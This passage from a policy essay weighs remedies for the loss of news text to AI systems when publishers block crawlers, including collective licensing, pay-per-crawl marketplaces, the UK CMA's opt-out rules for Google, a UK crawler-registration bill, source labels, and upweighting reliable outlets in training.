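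He would give legal protection to developers who respect machine-readable opt-outs, a more moderate proposal than letting anyone take anything. This would leave most of the web open but would not bring back the reporting that publishers have withheld.

### Collective licensing

Collective licensing lets one organisation sell rights on behalf of many publishers. If 20 AI companies each negotiated with 1,000 publishers, they would need 20,000 contracts. With a collective, the publishers sign 1,000 membership agreements and the AI companies sign 20 licences. The saving matters most for small papers, whose articles may be worth less to an AI company than the cost of negotiating for them.

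The Reuters Institute reports that SPUR, a coalition whose founders include the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian, is developing shared technical standards and a licensing framework, while its members remain free to make their own deals. Common terms could make those deals cheaper, but SPUR doesn't itself give any AI company access to more articles.

The RSL Collective plans to sell a single licence for all its members' content. It had about 1,500 media members when the Reuters Institute described it, but its licence was not yet active. Members could withdraw particular content or refuse particular licences, so an AI company might still not get the exclusives it most wanted.

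Extended collective licensing would also cover publishers that never joined the licensing body, unless they opted out. A small-town weekly could be included and paid without hiring a lawyer. This makes it one of the most promising remedies for local coverage, provided that AI companies buy the licence and that the price rises with a buyer's revenue. If every buyer were charged the same high price, large companies would get a complete national archive, but small developers couldn't afford the licence.

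Collective bargaining can stall, as it has in Denmark. A body representing almost the entire Danish news industry is taking OpenAI to court, and the dispute leaves OpenAI without a deal with any Danish publisher. ProRata did sign with the body and agreed to build a Danish chatbot that uses only licensed content. Publishers have more bargaining power when they act together, but if talks fail, an AI company may be left without a whole country's press rather than just one paper.

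According to Public Knowledge, the first two US court decisions on whether training on copyrighted books is fair use found that it was, and that the owners had no right to a licensing market. If courts treat news the same way, developers will have little reason to pay for training text they can already collect, and American publishers' bargaining power will depend largely on their ability to block crawlers.

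### Marketplaces and payment set by law

Cloudflare is testing a marketplace in which websites charge crawlers for each page. Like Microsoft's marketplace, this could suit small papers such as the weekly, but it would work much better for search than for training. If each page cost 1p, for example, opening 100,000 articles for search would cost £1,000. Collecting a trillion tokens for training, at 1,000 tokens a page, would cost £10 million, which few universities could afford.

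The marketplace's owner would also gain power. Radsch reports that Cloudflare appears set to keep 30% of publishers' earnings, and compares this with app stores' commissions. She recommends that governments ban discrimination against smaller publishers and developers and require marketplaces to disclose their rules and how they share revenue. If these measures kept small publishers from being excluded, they would improve coverage more than a lower commission would.

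A law could instead let every AI company use news if it pays a royalty. Because publishers couldn't refuse, this would restore more text than any voluntary scheme, and Peukert's economic model supports it. But publishers could no longer restrain AI companies by refusing, and whoever sets the royalty would gain influence over the press's finances.

The payment formula would matter as much as the total paid. At 1p per use, a national story that assistants used two million times would earn £20,000. The weekly's discovery about the councillor's brother, used to answer 50 residents, would earn 50p. A scheme meant to protect coverage would need to pay extra for reporting that no other outlet had, or pay newsrooms for original work regardless of how many people asked about it.

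### Separate permission for search and training

Zhu recommends that publishers sell search and training rights separately, since many of them already treat the two uses differently. A publisher that refuses training could then still help assistants answer questions about current news, whereas bundled rights force it to license both uses or neither.

In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to let publishers withhold pages from AI answers in Search, and from the training of the models behind them, without losing their place in ordinary results. At publishers' request, the CMA included fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. Google doesn't have to remove text it has already added to a model. It has nine months to comply fully and must at first report on its progress every six months, according to the CMA's announcement.

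The decision leaves the two uses bundled in Google-Extended, the control for the Gemini app. Google argued that splitting the control would let publishers take traffic from AI answers while refusing to contribute to the models that produce them. The CMA said it had seen no evidence that its aims required a split. This was probably a mistake for Gemini's news coverage, because a newspaper that objects only to training must also withdraw its current reporting from the app.

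Some publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves instead of trusting Google to honour a setting. The CMA decided that the total burden would be too great, because even a small burden on each site adds up across the web. Separate crawlers would make refusals easier to enforce but wouldn't by themselves add more reporting to AI answers.

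The CMA does not expect withdrawals from training to reduce quality significantly, because Google has a vast index and can pay for content. That is plausible for widely reported facts, but even a vast index cannot replace the only report about the councillor's brother, and Google has little commercial reason to pay the weekly for it.

The decision also bars Google from getting opted-out pages indirectly, for example by paying someone else to crawl them, but it allows Google to use open-source datasets that contain them. Publishers objected that this would let Google ignore their choices. The CMA replied that such datasets are available to anyone. The exception keeps more text in use, but it makes opting out less effective and may encourage publishers to fight the open archives that small developers depend on.

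Better controls for publishers don't necessarily give users more choice. In March, KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, argued that the CMA's proposed rules for Google would do little to give rival search engines the distribution and data they need to compete.

### Making crawlers identify themselves

The UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026), proposed by the Conservative MP Damian Hinds, would create a register of bot operators and set duties for them. According to Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*, bots would have to declare who runs them, how to contact the operator and what the content will be used for. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, considers the bill unlikely to become law without government backing. In October, senior figures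 from eight national newspapers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. New York state has passed a similar measure.

The bill could increase or reduce coverage. Hinds argues in PoliticsHome's *Anonymous bots are stealing from British businesses* (2026) that websites now have reason to block all bots, and that disclosure would reverse this. A newspaper that could reliably recognise a search crawler might let it in. But disclosure would also help the paper block crawlers that now get in disguised as ordinary readers, so some models would lose text that their developers now take without permission.

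Public Knowledge prefers a law requiring crawler operators to identify themselves over commercial blocking, because it would give publishers information without making a company like Cloudflare the gatekeeper. The cost of registering should be low, or the law could burden a student running a research crawler more than it burdens OpenAI. Operators that already hide their identity might also ignore the law, especially if they are abroad.

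### Telling users what is missing

IPPR recommends that AI tools become more transparent. The CMA requires Google to attribute publishers' content clearly in AI search answers and link to it. Attribution and links help users check an answer, but they don't reveal relevant reports that the assistant couldn't use.

A more useful label would list those reports. An assistant might tell the resident that its answer relies on the council's minutes and that it could not open the local weekly's two articles on the vote. Headlines are often public even when articles aren't, so the assistant could sometimes do this without bypassing a block. The answer would still omit the brother's role, but the resident would know where to look.

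Labels work only if people read them. In the Reuters Institute's research, only a third of users said they consistently click on the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never do, so the warning would need to appear in the answer itself. A simple count of sources could mislead, since five links might all lead to copies of the same agency report.

### Giving reliable text more weight

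Developers can respond to opt-outs without buying or collecting more text. If accurate outlets make up a smaller share of the training text, a developer can train the model on those outlets' remaining articles more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that highly rated outlets' share of FineWeb fell. To undo that fall, a developer would need to train the model on those outlets' text about 1.8 times.

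This could reduce the influence of unreliable sites that stayed open, but a model can't learn the weekly's discovery from extra copies of other papers. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise passages word for word, which could lead to new copyright disputes.

Someone also has to decide which outlets count as reliable. If several developers used the same ratings, the rating service would gain power over all their models, and a mistake about one newspaper would affect them all. Small papers that the service had never rated might get no extra weight. Developers could limit the damage by publishing how much weight they give each outlet and by checking individual reports against public records, though such checks would be slow and expensive for local news.
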